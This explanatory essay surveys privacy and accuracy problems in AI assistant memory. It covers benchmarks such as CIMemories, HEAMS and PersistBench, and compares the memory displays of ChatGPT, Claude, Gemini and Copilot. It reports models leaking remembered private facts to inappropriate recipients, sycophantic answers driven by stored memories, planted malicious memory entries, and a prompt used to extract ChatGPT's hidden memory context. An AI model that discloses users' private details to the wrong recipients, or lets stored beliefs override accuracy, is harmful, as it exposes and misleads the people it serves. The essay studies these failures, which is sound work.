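Some participants agreed that a message was sensitive but didn't think the whole conversation should be kept out of memory because of it. One pointed out that a long-running chat can contain months or years of unrelated material. Another suggested removing the identifying details and keeping the rest. Excluding whole conversations is easy to explain and avoids having to decide where a disclosure begins and ends. But it works badly in a product like Claude, which saves memories during the chat. If the sensitive remark comes in the thirtieth message, the system has to either keep the memories it has already saved or go back and remove them.

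*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of an AI companion, suggests a narrower rule that limits when a memory can be used. A user could restrict something they said about work to later discussions of the same concern, while still letting the companion use selected details of their schedule when giving advice about sleep. This would preserve more useful information, but it would require a model to judge what each later conversation is about, which is harder than deciding whether a message mentions health.

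Fiction causes a different kind of error. One participant noted that FENCE could correctly detect trauma in a story that the writer wanted the assistant to remember for the next chapter. The researchers told the models in the classification test that fictional scenarios don't automatically fall outside a category, which makes this error likely. If a novelist's narrator was abused as a child, FENCE would prevent the worst outcome, a memory entry stating that the novelist was abused. But it would do this by keeping the plot out of memory, and by default it would also delete the chat.

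Rules can also exclude the information that makes memory useful. The health category includes disability, so FENCE's default settings would probably exclude a chat in which a blind user explains that they use a screen reader. Many of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed were glad not to repeat this kind of instruction. The user can deselect the health category, but then every symptom they mention becomes eligible for memory. The career category poses the same problem. One participant left their professional background unprotected so they wouldn't have to explain it again, but that choice could also allow the assistant to remember a future job search.

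Xu and colleagues argue that protection did not reduce usefulness, because participants agreed more strongly that FENCE met their requirements. A one-hour session can't establish this, because the effects of a missing memory appear weeks later, when the assistant suggests a recipe the user can't eat or asks a question they have already answered. The researchers also note that four participants protected all 15 categories. Since all 15 were selected from the start, some of the four may have just left the settings alone.

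Their better argument is that storing something unwanted is a worse mistake than failing to store something useful. If the assistant fails to store a useful fact, the user can repeat it. If it stores an unwanted one, the user has to find the entry, delete it and trust that it is gone. Several participants accepted some overprotection for this reason. The argument is convincing for an affair or a psychiatric diagnosis, which a user may badly want kept out and would rarely need to mention again. It is weaker for the use of a screen reader, which the user would have to mention constantly and may not mind the assistant knowing about.

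### Missing what no single message states

FENCE checks what the user types, but a memory system can store conclusions that no message states. Monteiro and colleagues describe a woman who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. From that request, a model could infer something about her health, her role at work and her relationship with her manager. Harmless remarks from different chats can also add up to something sensitive, as in Garimella's example of the engineer from Berlin. FENCE's classification test tells the model not to infer circumstances that the message doesn't support. This is sensible for sorting messages, but it means the check can pass a message from which the memory system later draws further conclusions.

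Checking each entry just before the system stores it would catch more of these inferences and also cover information from other sources. Xu and colleagues recommend applying the same rules to documents and connected apps. Otherwise, an assistant could keep a diagnosis out of memory when the user types it, then store it from an email.

A category called "personal identifying information" sounds as if it covers only the user, and one participant pointed out that it might not prompt people to think about somebody else's details. FENCE has a separate category for private information about relatives and close friends, so it is one of the few memory controls that could keep a friend's secret out of storage without the user having to think of it at the time.

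### Rules, temporary chats, questions and cleanup

A user can keep information out of memory by setting a rule, opening a temporary chat, answering a question before the assistant saves each entry, or deleting the entry afterwards. These methods differ mainly in when the user has to decide.

| Method | When the user decides | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | Once, in advance | Remarks the user didn't plan to make | Treats everything in a category alike |
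| Temporary chat | Usually before the first message | A conversation the user knows will be private | Doesn't help with unplanned remarks |
| Asking before each write | When the system is about to store something | Exceptions and doubtful inferences | Interrupts the user |
| Later cleanup | After the system has stored something | Mistakes the user notices | Depends on the user looking |

Temporary chats suit people who know what they are about to disclose. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users can't reopen such a chat from their history unless they save it, which turns it into a regular chat that memory may then use. Someone who wants to keep advice about a divorce therefore has to choose between losing the advice and letting memory use the conversation.

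A Claude user can turn memory off for one chat and still keep the chat in their history. Anthropic explains that the user has to do this before the first message and can't change it afterwards. Claude then doesn't save anything from the chat to memory, but it can still find the chat when it searches past conversations, a distinction that few users are likely to know.

ChatGPT also has locked chats, which come closer to protecting a conversation partway through. OpenAI states that new messages in a locked chat don't personalize regular chats, but that locking doesn't remove what ChatGPT has already remembered. Locking a chat after saying too much therefore protects only later messages, which doesn't solve the problem for the many people in the survey who realized what they had disclosed only after sending it.

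If the assistant asks before saving each memory, users don't have to plan ahead, and they see the proposed entry while they still know what they meant. A novelist could immediately reject "User experienced childhood abuse". People may also want control after a memory is saved. One companion user interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while another cared more about being able to mark stored information as wrong or outdated. The researchers treat these as controls over different things, since a person can agree to an assistant storing a fact and still object when the assistant mentions it.

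The usual objection to asking is that it wears people out. *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how models choose between options that include ignoring a memory and asking about it, and warns that an agent that asks too often may frustrate users and shift mental work onto them. For ChatGPT's older list, the burden might have been modest. At the rate of saving found in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, asking would have meant fewer than one question for every three conversations. Asking would be harder with a system that continually rewrites a summary in the background, because the system makes many small changes when the user isn't there to answer.

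People could also start dismissing frequent questions without reading them, and the questions interrupt whatever the user is doing. Someone writing about a bereavement may not want to consider a storage request. Taheri and colleagues suggested a similar control to disabled users, who had mixed responses.

Cleaning up memory later takes no effort at the time and lets users judge the full entry, but most people don't do it or don't know how. Even those who find the right page in ChatGPT may have more to check, because OpenAI tells users to look in archived chats, files and connected apps as well as the saved memory and the original chat. A permanent delete button also doesn't let users reactivate what they removed, as participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* wanted to do with some conversations.

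Claude already has a standing rule that keeps sensitive topics out of memory by default, though Anthropic wrote it, not the user. Xu and colleagues point out that the topics Anthropic names don't include emotional vulnerability, negative self-image or a secret job search, though its phrase "other similar areas" might cover some of them. One switch controls all sensitive topics. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as a reason to turn it on, but a user who does so to get suitable recipes also lets Claude remember their religion and politics.

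Separate switches for each category, as in FENCE, would fix part of this, and the assistant could handle exceptions by asking the user. It could keep health information out by default but, when a user mentions an allergy, ask whether to remember that one fact. It could also ask about messages that only arguably fit a category, where both models and human judges did worst. Claude already has some of these features. The first time it declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on saving for these topics. If the user does, Claude gives a notice each time it saves something on one of them, but only after saving it.

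## When a stored fact is used in the wrong setting

Rules about what to store can't determine how an assistant later uses the facts it has saved. An assistant might save the fact that a user's doctor has raised the dose of their blood pressure medicine. The user may find this useful when they next write to the doctor. But in a 2025 experiment, a model with a similar fact in its memory included it, with the exact date, in a message to a financial aid office.

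An assistant can break a norm by storing a fact or by using it later. An entry about an affair may break a norm even if no reply ever mentions it. The entry about the medicine broke no norm until it reached someone who had no reason to know, and that later use doesn't make it wrong to have stored the fact.

Keeping an entry can also become wrong as time passes, even if the recipient and task stay the same. In the interviews for *Before Bringing It Up*, one person preferred that a companion not keep a passing mood, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough". Asking about the mood during that week might seem considerate, but asking six months later would treat the user as if they hadn't changed.

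### Facts that reach the wrong recipient

The experiment with the financial aid office comes from *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models can tell which remembered facts belong in a message. For each of ten fictional people, a language model took three life events, such as an affair or a promotion, and listed roughly 147 facts about how they had affected the person's money, health, housing and so on. The researchers wrote 49 tasks by hand, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a bank's loan officer for a loan.

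GPT-5 then labeled which facts each task required and which would be inappropriate to share. It labeled each fact ten times in each of three characters, taken from surveys by the privacy scholar Alan Westin: a person who distrusts organizations that ask for personal data, one who weighs the benefits against the intrusion, and one who is mostly trusting. The researchers kept a label only if all 30 answers agreed. On average, a task had 7 facts labeled necessary, 84 labeled inappropriate and 56 left unscored.

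The tested model received all the stored facts about a person, in the format ChatGPT used for its memories in September 2025, and wrote the message. Its instructions were to consider the memories, which may have encouraged it to use too many. Another model, the judge, checked which facts the message contained.

The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that a model revealed in at least one task where it should have withheld them. Each model wrote five drafts per task, and a fact counted as revealed if it appeared in any of them. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the messages included.

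| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The top figure of 69% treats a fact as leaked if any draft reveals it, so it does not mean that two messages in three contained a leak. If a model has probability *p* of revealing a fact in any one draft, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* drafts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. On the benchmark's averages, a typical fact is off limits in about 26 tasks, so five drafts of each give the model about 130 chances to leak it. If those chances were equal and independent, Qwen3 would reach 69% by revealing the fact in only about 0.9% of drafts, and GPT-5 would reach 25% by revealing it in about 0.2%.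 Real leaks cluster around particular facts and tasks, so these rates are only a rough guide, but the measure is still better suited to estimating whether a fact will ever leak than how risky the next email is.

The build-up is a risk for someone who uses an assistant every day. With one draft per task, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Drafts from identical prompts also revealed different facts, so a user who found one draft clean learned little about the next.

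Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that when models commit fewer violations, it is usually because they also leave out necessary facts. This was true of GPT-5 when they told it to be cautious, since it committed fewer violations but also included fewer of the necessary facts. Their argument is less convincing when different models are compared. GPT-5 included almost as many necessary facts as Qwen3 with little more than a third of the violations, and Mistral did badly on both measures.

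Many of the leaked facts were on the same subject as the message. When GPT-5 wrote to the financial aid office, it included about 82% of the necessary financial facts, but also revealed 14% of the financial facts it should have left out. Other leaks are harder to explain, such as a divorce case number in a message to a benefits coordinator at work, or a record of weight loss in a loan application. The researchers suggest that training rewards models for being helpful, and that including everything is an easy way to earn that reward. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that further training could make a model worse at separating necessary memories from inappropriate ones.

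All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Current assistants may do better, because many newer models reason before answering, and this reduced violations in a Qwen model with almost no loss of completeness.

### A rule that passes on only what the task needs

CIMemories gave the model every fact. A memory system that retrieves only some of them might prevent leaks before the model starts writing. *HEAMS* (Holistic Evaluation of Agent Memory Systems; Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested several such systems. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed it with funding from Mozilla. Its ten open-source benchmarks cover performance, cost, privacy, security and the user's control over what the system stores. HEAMS reports these scores separately because a system that stores nothing would protect privacy perfectly but be useless.

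HEAMS connects different memory systems to the same agent, so that differences in the results come from the memory system and its connection. It can also add rules that a language model applies before the memory system stores an entry or passes one to the agent. Goel and colleagues think the agent should not make these decisions itself, because it will use whatever helps it finish its task. Several agents may also share one memory, and the least careful of them could then expose the user's information.

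The privacy benchmark has 729 fictional tasks, 500 of them emails and the rest chat messages, in areas such as health care, education and family life. Each task comes with details that the message may include and details that it should not, about three of each on average. The memory system received all these details without labels showing which were which. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then wrote the message from whatever the system retrieved.

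| Memory system | Tasks with a leak | Helpful answers | Helpful and leak-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Stored entries copied into the prompt | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 62.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem, Mila's own prototype | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the rule | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

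Retrieval alone did little to prevent leaks. Unless a rule controlled what the memory system passed on, an agent with any of the five systems wrote fewer messages that were both helpful and leak-free than an agent with no memory.

Under the rule in the last row, a small model, GPT-4o mini, had to examine each entry that MilaMem had retrieved. It could pass on ordinary facts if they were relevant, but private facts only if the task clearly needed them and they were appropriate for the recipient. It had to withhold anything doubtful. With the rule, about 188 fewer tasks had a leak and about 35 fewer answers were helpful. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, although nearly a third of the messages still revealed something they shouldn't have. The share of tasks with a leak fell more for health care, from 62% to 28%, than for messages involving friends, from 70% to 54%. This may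 be because it is harder to say what a message to a friend needs.

Goel and colleagues tried the rule only with MilaMem and ran each configuration once. They also switched off the agent's reasoning, which may have increased leaks if the effect Mireshghallah and colleagues saw in Qwen holds for other models.

### One email, scored two ways

HEAMS gives its judge a worked example in which John Doe emails a contact, Sarah, to summarize a discussion about therapy methods. The email mentions that a client, Emily, practices mindfulness every day, feels more grounded and has fewer intrusive thoughts. Emily is undergoing therapy using two methods, the Mindful Acceptance Approach and the Integrated Behavioral Framework, and that detail should have stayed private.

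The judge breaks this detail into three claims: Emily is in therapy, her therapy uses one method, and it also uses the other. The email names neither method, but Sarah can infer from it that Emily is in therapy. HEAMS treats a partial disclosure as a full leak, so the email counts as leaking the whole detail.

Suppose the task also protected Emily's surname and employer, and the email left both out. Suppose the task also allowed three other details, and the email included two of them. The scores would then be as follows.

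| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Protected details leaked | 1 of 3 |
| Task counted as having a leak | Yes |
| Allowed details included | 2 of 3 |
| Helpful | Yes, if a judge rates the email "Good" or "Excellent" |
| Helpful and leak-free | No |

The judge in CIMemories would record no violation for the same email, because it counts a fact as revealed only when the message explicitly states all of it. The highest rates in the two studies therefore measure different things. The 69% in CIMemories is the share of facts that a model ever stated in full where it shouldn't have, and the 72% in HEAMS is the share of messages that gave away at least part of such a fact.

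HEAMS's measure also does not account for severity, so a hint that someone is in therapy counts as much as their full diagnosis. It includes some noise too, because the agent with no memory had nothing stored to leak, and its 2.9% must come from the wording of the task, lucky guesses or judging errors. Goel and colleagues did not check their judges against human ratings.

### Whose norms the labels represent

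The people in both benchmarks are fictional, so nobody whose own privacy was at stake labeled the facts. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 play three characters and discarded every fact on which the characters disagreed. This left only clear cases, which makes the remaining violations hard to excuse. But the characters' agreement may reflect GPT-5's own habits rather than what three different people would think. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so it was graded against its own judgments. The researchers rely on earlier findings that models either agree with people about what is private or are more cautious. If GPT-5 was more cautious, some of the violations are messages that most people would have been happy to send.

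HEAMS reuses tasks and labels that Lan, Inan and colleagues created to train models in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Goel and colleagues did not check whether the labels match real norms. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which appears to describe the same dataset, reports that GPT-4 generated the data. So both benchmarks measure whether a model follows OpenAI models' estimates of people's norms.

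Those norms may be wrong in important ways. Both benchmarks assume that the recipient of a fact matters a great deal, but the recipient had no detectable effect in the survey by Tran and colleagues. That survey covered a different kind of sharing, so it doesn't show that the labels are wrong. Researchers could settle this by giving a sample of the tasks to people who write such messages and comparing their answers with the labels.

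HEAMS also says that a user's rule should override the default norms. This is sensible for the user's own medicine or salary, but not for a friend's secret.

### When only the user reads the answer

Memory can also make an answer worse even when only the user sees it. Contextual integrity is less helpful here because no new person learns anything. The user's complaint is that something they once said is distorting the answer to an unrelated question.

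*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two versions of this problem. The first is irrelevant recall, as when a question about a blood test gets an answer full of references to the user's bad experiences at school. The second is sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. The benchmark has 200 scenarios for each, plus 100 in which the model should use its memories, to catch models that avoid these mistakes by ignoring memory altogether.

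| Model | Irrelevant recall | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are far higher than users should expect in ordinary conversations, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the most effective ones. They also counted a scenario as a failure if any one of the model's three answers was bad. The comparisons are more informative than the rates themselves. When the researchers swapped memories at random between scenarios, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level, so the content of the memories caused many of the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always used a helpful memory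 and fairly rarely brought up an irrelevant one, which suggests that a model can do both.

Sycophancy is harder for users to guard against when it comes from memory. Normally, a user who wants an unbiased answer can leave their opinion out of the question. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether the Great Wall is visible from space. If the assistant remembers that the user learned at school that it was, the answer may lean toward that claim even though the question was neutral.

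Xiang and colleagues connected two models to seven memory systems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of factual questions correctly without memory, but 56 to 63% with it. The share of sycophantic answers rose from 19% to between 32 and 43%. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, lost even more accuracy. With three of the systems, about six in ten of Qwen's errors came after the system had found the relevant memory, so better retrieval would not have prevented them.

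Reminding the model to use memory only when appropriate had mixed effects. The reminder raised DeepSeek's accuracy by about 32 points when a memory conflicted with evidence and the model had the full conversation history. But it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points when the model was supposed to consider the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" usually made the results worse.

### When a companion should mention the past

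People who use AI companions often want them to bring up the past, so timing matters a lot to them. *Before Bringing It Up* includes interviews with eight such users about specific times a companion remembered or forgot something. One was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked if they were okay, because they had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another said they wanted an iced drink, and the companion still reminded them not to have anything cold. In one role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe the user's fear of thunder. All three memories seem to have been accurate.

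The users preferred the companion to show its memory through what it did. One praised it for asking whether the last batch of jasmine had dried, because the question continued something the user and companion had been doing together. Another described a character who repeated an old gesture, putting the user's hand in his pocket without saying that he remembered it.

The researchers turned these accounts into a prompt called Reconsider. For each memory, the model has to check whether it is still true, whether the user allows this use of it, whether it would improve the reply, whether this is the right moment, and how much can be concluded from it. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without saying so, mentions it, or asks permission first. The researchers write that "implicit use is still use," so a user who bans a topic has not agreed to let it influence replies unseen. Asking permission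 can also remind the user of something they didn't want brought up.

Two AI judges compared 400 pairs of replies, with and without the Reconsider prompt, and preferred those with it by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The judges often disagreed, and no companion users rated the replies. The prompt could also make a model hold back too much. In one scenario, a user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the background information included two likely worries, a late project and a lease renewal. With Reconsider, the model mentioned neither and left the user to explain. Both judges preferred the ordinary reply, which mentioned both worries and asked which one the user meant.

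### Whether controlling use is enough

If an assistant used every fact only where it belonged, unwanted entries would do little harm, and designers might not need to limit what it stores. Checking each fact at the time of use would also spare users from having to say in advance when it should apply, which one of the disabled users whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed could not do. The rule in HEAMS shows that such a check can prevent many leaks with modest drawbacks.

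But these checks are sometimes wrong, and the system has to repeat them every time it retrieves a stored entry. An instruction such as Reconsider is weaker still, because the model can read everything it has been told to ignore. To withhold an entry from the model, a filter has to remove it before it enters the context window.

Filtering out irrelevant memories can also block helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the assistant only the memories that closely resembled the question. With a strict enough threshold, irrelevant recall fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, irrelevant recall fell only to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed.

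The number of stored facts also matters. In one experiment, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts fixed and gradually added inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while its messages remained as complete as before. The model saw every fact in this experiment, and a good filter would presumably reduce the effect.

An outdated entry can mislead a model even when the memory system also retrieves the current one. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a memory system called A-Mem retrieved both a user's old preference and the updated one in nearly 99% of cases, but Qwen3-8B followed the right one only 24% of the time. With another system, Mem0, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 53% when only the updated preference was retrieved and 26% when both were. DeepSeek reached 73% with A-Mem, so stronger models may partly solve this, but removing the old entry would help any model.

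A check on replies also does nothing about a partner who opens the memory page, or about norms against keeping the information at all.

Controls on storage are also error-prone. Goel and colleagues gave MilaMem rules such as a ban on retaining health information and tested each rule on the same 96 facts. Across all the rules, the system blocked the fact in 81 of the 96 cases where a rule prohibited it, but also in 164 of the 1,056 cases where the rule allowed it. The wrongly blocked facts were then unavailable for later tasks, whereas a fact that a use filter wrongly withholds stays in storage.

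In a separate test, Goel and colleagues planted malicious entries in MilaMem's memory and counted how often the agent's answers resisted them. Resistance was 40% with no check, 82% with a check on use, 85% with a check on storage and 89% with both. They had used examples from the benchmark to write the rules, so all three results with checks are probably too high. Resisting attacks is also a different problem from protecting privacy, but the test suggests that each check catches some things the other misses.

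Whether it matters more to check a fact before storing it or before using it depends on the fact. A person might need a divorce case number in two or three messages in their life, and can easily look it up, so storing it has little benefit. The dose of a daily medicine is useful in many conversations about health and in hardly any others, so it makes more sense to store it and control where it is used.

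## Ways of showing memory to its user

A user can catch a false entry, or a true one used in the wrong place, only if the product makes it visible. In spring 2025, Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog called Cleo and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. The new picture included a large sign he hadn't asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT said that the sign suited the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

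### What a display can reveal

A memory display can show users four things, which the sign in Willison's dog picture illustrates. It can show what the system has stored, in this case a note that Willison is based in Half Moon Bay. It can show where the note came from, here a series of 2024 chats about local elections, restaurants and pelicans. It can also show when the system uses the note, such as while drawing a dog, and whether the note changed the answer, in this case whether the sign would have been missing without it.

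An assistant can have a memory in its context window without the memory affecting its answer, though the two are easy to confuse. Willison cites an investigation by Johann Rehberger that suggested ChatGPT added a summary of past chats to every new conversation. If so, the note about Half Moon Bay was also in the context window when Willison asked about databases, but it probably made no difference to the answer.

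The only direct way to find out whether a memory changed an answer is to ask the same question again without that memory. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, a careful user would need to compare several answers with the memory and several without it. ChatGPT's explanation of the sign can't establish whether the memory changed the answer, because a model can write a plausible account of its reasons even when that account is wrong.

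### Six forms of display

| Form | What is stored | Where it came from | When it is used | Whether it changed the answer | What attention it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of entries | Yes, item by item | Only if entries link to chats | No | No | Grows with the list |
| Written summary | In outline | Rarely | No | No | Quick to read, but needs rereading after each rewrite |
| Editable file | Yes, in full | Only if the file records it | No | No | Reading, plus the work of editing |
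| Notice at the moment of writing | The new item, if the notice quotes it | Yes, since the user has just typed it | No | No | A glance at every save |
| Citation at the moment of use | Only the items cited | Often | Yes | Only a hint | A glance at each reply, and a click to check |
| Asking the assistant | Whatever the model reports | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only a guess | The user has to think of asking |

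A list lets people judge each entry separately and delete one without affecting the rest. An early design, *Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023), showed a chatbot's memory as objects that the user could also edit, hide from the model, summarize or share between conversations. Because users could hide an item without deleting it, they could control what the model used separately from what the system kept. The paper presents the design as a prototype for exploring the idea, so it shows that such a display is possible but not that it helps people.

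Conflicting entries are hard to notice in a list because the user has to remember one while reading another, perhaps much further down the page. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes how an assistant may save a new editing rule, keep the old one, and then switch between them. In *Semantic Commit* (2025), Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues built an interface that flags existing entries that may conflict with information the user adds, and suggests revisions. Twelve people tried it on game design documents and on a list like ChatGPT's memories. Half of them first had the software flag the conflicts without rewriting anything, then dealt with each one, although they could have had it revise everything at once. This suggests that some people want to see what a change affects before a model makes it, but 12 people are too few to say how many.

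A written summary takes less effort to read and can show how facts relate to each other, but a model chooses the wording. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026), the writer told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, and the fact appeared in her summary in English. Translation does little harm here, but it could matter more for a remark about a quarrel or an illness.

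Summaries also work badly for some uses of memory. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user said they had relied on saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" to set how ChatGPT behaved, so they needed the entries to stay the same. OpenAI says that saved memories remain until the user deletes them, whereas details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as helpful.

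An editable file lets the user read and change the stored text directly. Anthropic gives the example of a company that has changed its name. The user corrects the name in one file, and the assistant uses the new name in every later conversation. Editing takes more work than clicking "delete", but it lets the user keep the useful part of an entry. For example, if an assistant has turned "can't eat gluten" into "has coeliac disease", the user could restore what they said and still get suitable recipes.

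Notices appear when users can most easily check what was saved, because they still remember what they meant. Each one takes little attention, but they add up, so a product has to choose when to show them. Claude reserves them for sensitive topics. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't save these topics at all on older versions of the mobile app, which can't display the notice. Without a rule that makes saving depend on showing a notice, users can't infer from the absence of a notice that the assistant has saved nothing. FENCE shows a banner in the opposite case, when the system is keeping a chat out of memory.

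Citations need almost no attention from the user until an answer looks odd, when the user can follow them to the entry or chat that may have caused it. But they cover only what the assistant uses, so a user could read citations every day and never learn of an entry about an affair that no reply has drawn on.

Users can ask an assistant what it remembers without knowing anything about its settings, which may be why so many people try it. But the answer comes from the same kind of model whose behavior they want to check. Ellis found that asking Gemini what it remembered gave inconsistent results and didn't always reveal how much it had stored. It can also be hard to tell whether a feature displays stored facts or just asks the model about them. Android Authority found an unreleased "Personal snapshot" entry in Gemini's settings that looked like a page of stored facts, but tapping it only opened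 a chat and sent the question "What do you know about me?"

### What the four products show in late 2026

The table is based on the companies' help pages, except for the details of Gemini's new summary, which come from Ellis and from Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026). A dash means these sources describe no such display.

| Product | Memory page | What the user can change there | Notice of a write | Display at the moment of use |
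|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, or the older list of saved memories | Correct the summary; ask ChatGPT not to mention something; delete entries from the list | — | "Sources" below a reply |
| Claude | Topic files | Edit or delete any file | For sensitive topics, if the user has turned them on | Links to past chats that a search has found |
| Gemini | A summary sorted into categories | Edit the text, or type a request to add or remove details | — | Gemini tries to say what it used; the user can regenerate a reply without personalization |
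| Copilot | A list of saved memories | Delete one or all | "Memory updated" | — |

ChatGPT shows users the most about how it uses memory. Sources, shown below a reply, can list a past chat, saved memory, custom instruction, file or email that contributed to it. Depending on the source, the user may be able to open it, correct it, delete it or mark it as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. Users can also highlight a passage on the summary page and type a correction. They may see an option there called "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to a fact without deleting its source. A user could easily mistake this for forgetting. The option may help someone who finds a subject painful, but it won't stop OpenAI from holding the information.

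Claude's strength is in showing what it has stored, since users can open and rewrite each topic file. It cites past chats that it finds by searching, but Anthropic doesn't describe similar citations for topic files. If Claude suggests a short email because a file records that the user likes them short, the user may have to work out the reason alone. On the web and desktop, Claude marks any chat that the user started with memory off by showing a crossed-out icon beside the title.

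Google has repeatedly changed how Gemini shows users what it remembers. Grush reported in August that an activity log had largely replaced Gemini's readable list of memories. In November, Google introduced a summary that covers the user's background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and keeps a history of changes. Officially, the summary is available only in English to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge and Ellis both opened it from free accounts outside the country. It also draws on connected apps, so it can include facts the user never typed into a chat.

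Gemini also has the only control in the table that lets a user directly check whether memory changed an answer. Google describes an option called "Try without personalization", which regenerates a personalized reply without the personalization. A user who gets the same restaurant recommendation both times has some reason to think that memory made little difference. The user can also turn personalization off for a whole chat, but a new chat makes a cleaner comparison, because Gemini can still draw on earlier messages in an existing one, including any replies that memory shaped. ChatGPT and Claude users can run the same test by hand by asking the question again in a chat without memory.

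Google says Gemini will try to refer to the information it used from connected apps, and that users can ask about it when Gemini doesn't. According to 9to5Google, users can also ask whether a reply drew on past chats. Both methods depend on the model to report its own use of memory correctly.

Copilot shows its memories as a plain list, and Microsoft describes ways to delete entries but not to edit them. To correct an entry that is partly wrong, a user has to delete it and tell Copilot the correct version. The list may also include entries the user didn't approve, because another Microsoft page, dated February 2026, says that Microsoft 365 Copilot "automatically saves key information".

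### What Willison could no longer see

Willison had no complaint about ChatGPT's original list of notes, because he could check at any time exactly what the system had recorded and delete anything unhelpful. In his view, the chat-history recall that OpenAI introduced in April 2025 removed that control completely.

He cared because he tests language models, and his results depend on knowing what is in the context window. He had once asked ChatGPT to guess where a photo was taken, then had to repeat the whole experiment when he realized that it had access to earlier chats showing he was in Half Moon Bay. He also didn't want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his work. Without a readable list, he couldn't check beforehand what might enter a conversation, and he found out afterwards only when a memory left a visible trace such as a sign.

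The settings page didn't show the text behind this recall, so he used a prompt shared by another user that asked ChatGPT to print, word for word, the material under four headings. The result described his programming interests, his cooking and, at some length, his love of pelicans. It also included facts he had never told ChatGPT in a chat, such as the age of his account, his average message length, and how many of his recent messages counted as "good" or "bad" interaction quality.

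Reading all this gave him some comfort, because the summary was more sensible than he had feared, but he remained deeply unhappy that the system put it into his conversations without his permission. So a list had let him both see what was stored and control what the model received. A page that displayed the summary would have restored only his ability to see what was stored.

Willison wanted memory that stayed inside a project, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as project-only memory. ChatGPT has since added the summary page, Sources and, for some users, a way to switch back to the older list. If Willison repeated the pelican request today, Sources might show an old chat about Half Moon Bay below the picture. These features restore much of what he lost, but the summary is less exact than his old notes, since OpenAI calls it a high-level view that doesn't necessarily include everything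 memory can use.

### Liking a display and understanding the memory

In one experiment, giving a chatbot memory lowered people's ratings of it when the memory was hidden and raised them when the chatbot visualized the memory. This gives companies a good reason to build a display, but it doesn't show that people who saw the display knew what the chatbot had stored.

People can like a display without understanding what the assistant has stored, because a display may please them for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A neat page of categories can reassure someone who reads only the first paragraph, or persuade them that they have seen everything. A long list might annoy its readers but teach them more. People may also want different things from a display. The forum user wanted the old list back because they needed entries that wouldn't change, while Ellis welcomed Gemini's summary because he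 wanted an easy overview.

Researchers could measure how well people understand what is stored by comparing their beliefs with the store. They could also test understanding of the other parts of a display, for example by asking which chat an entry came from or whether a reply would have been different without it. Most displays reveal much more about what is stored than about how it changed a reply, so someone could understand the first well and the second badly.

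### A proposal to require editable memory

In December 2025, Feng, Kim and colleagues proposed in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that regulators set requirements for the interfaces of AI agents. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that a law could require. One is memory that users can inspect and edit, including characteristics the agent has inferred about them.

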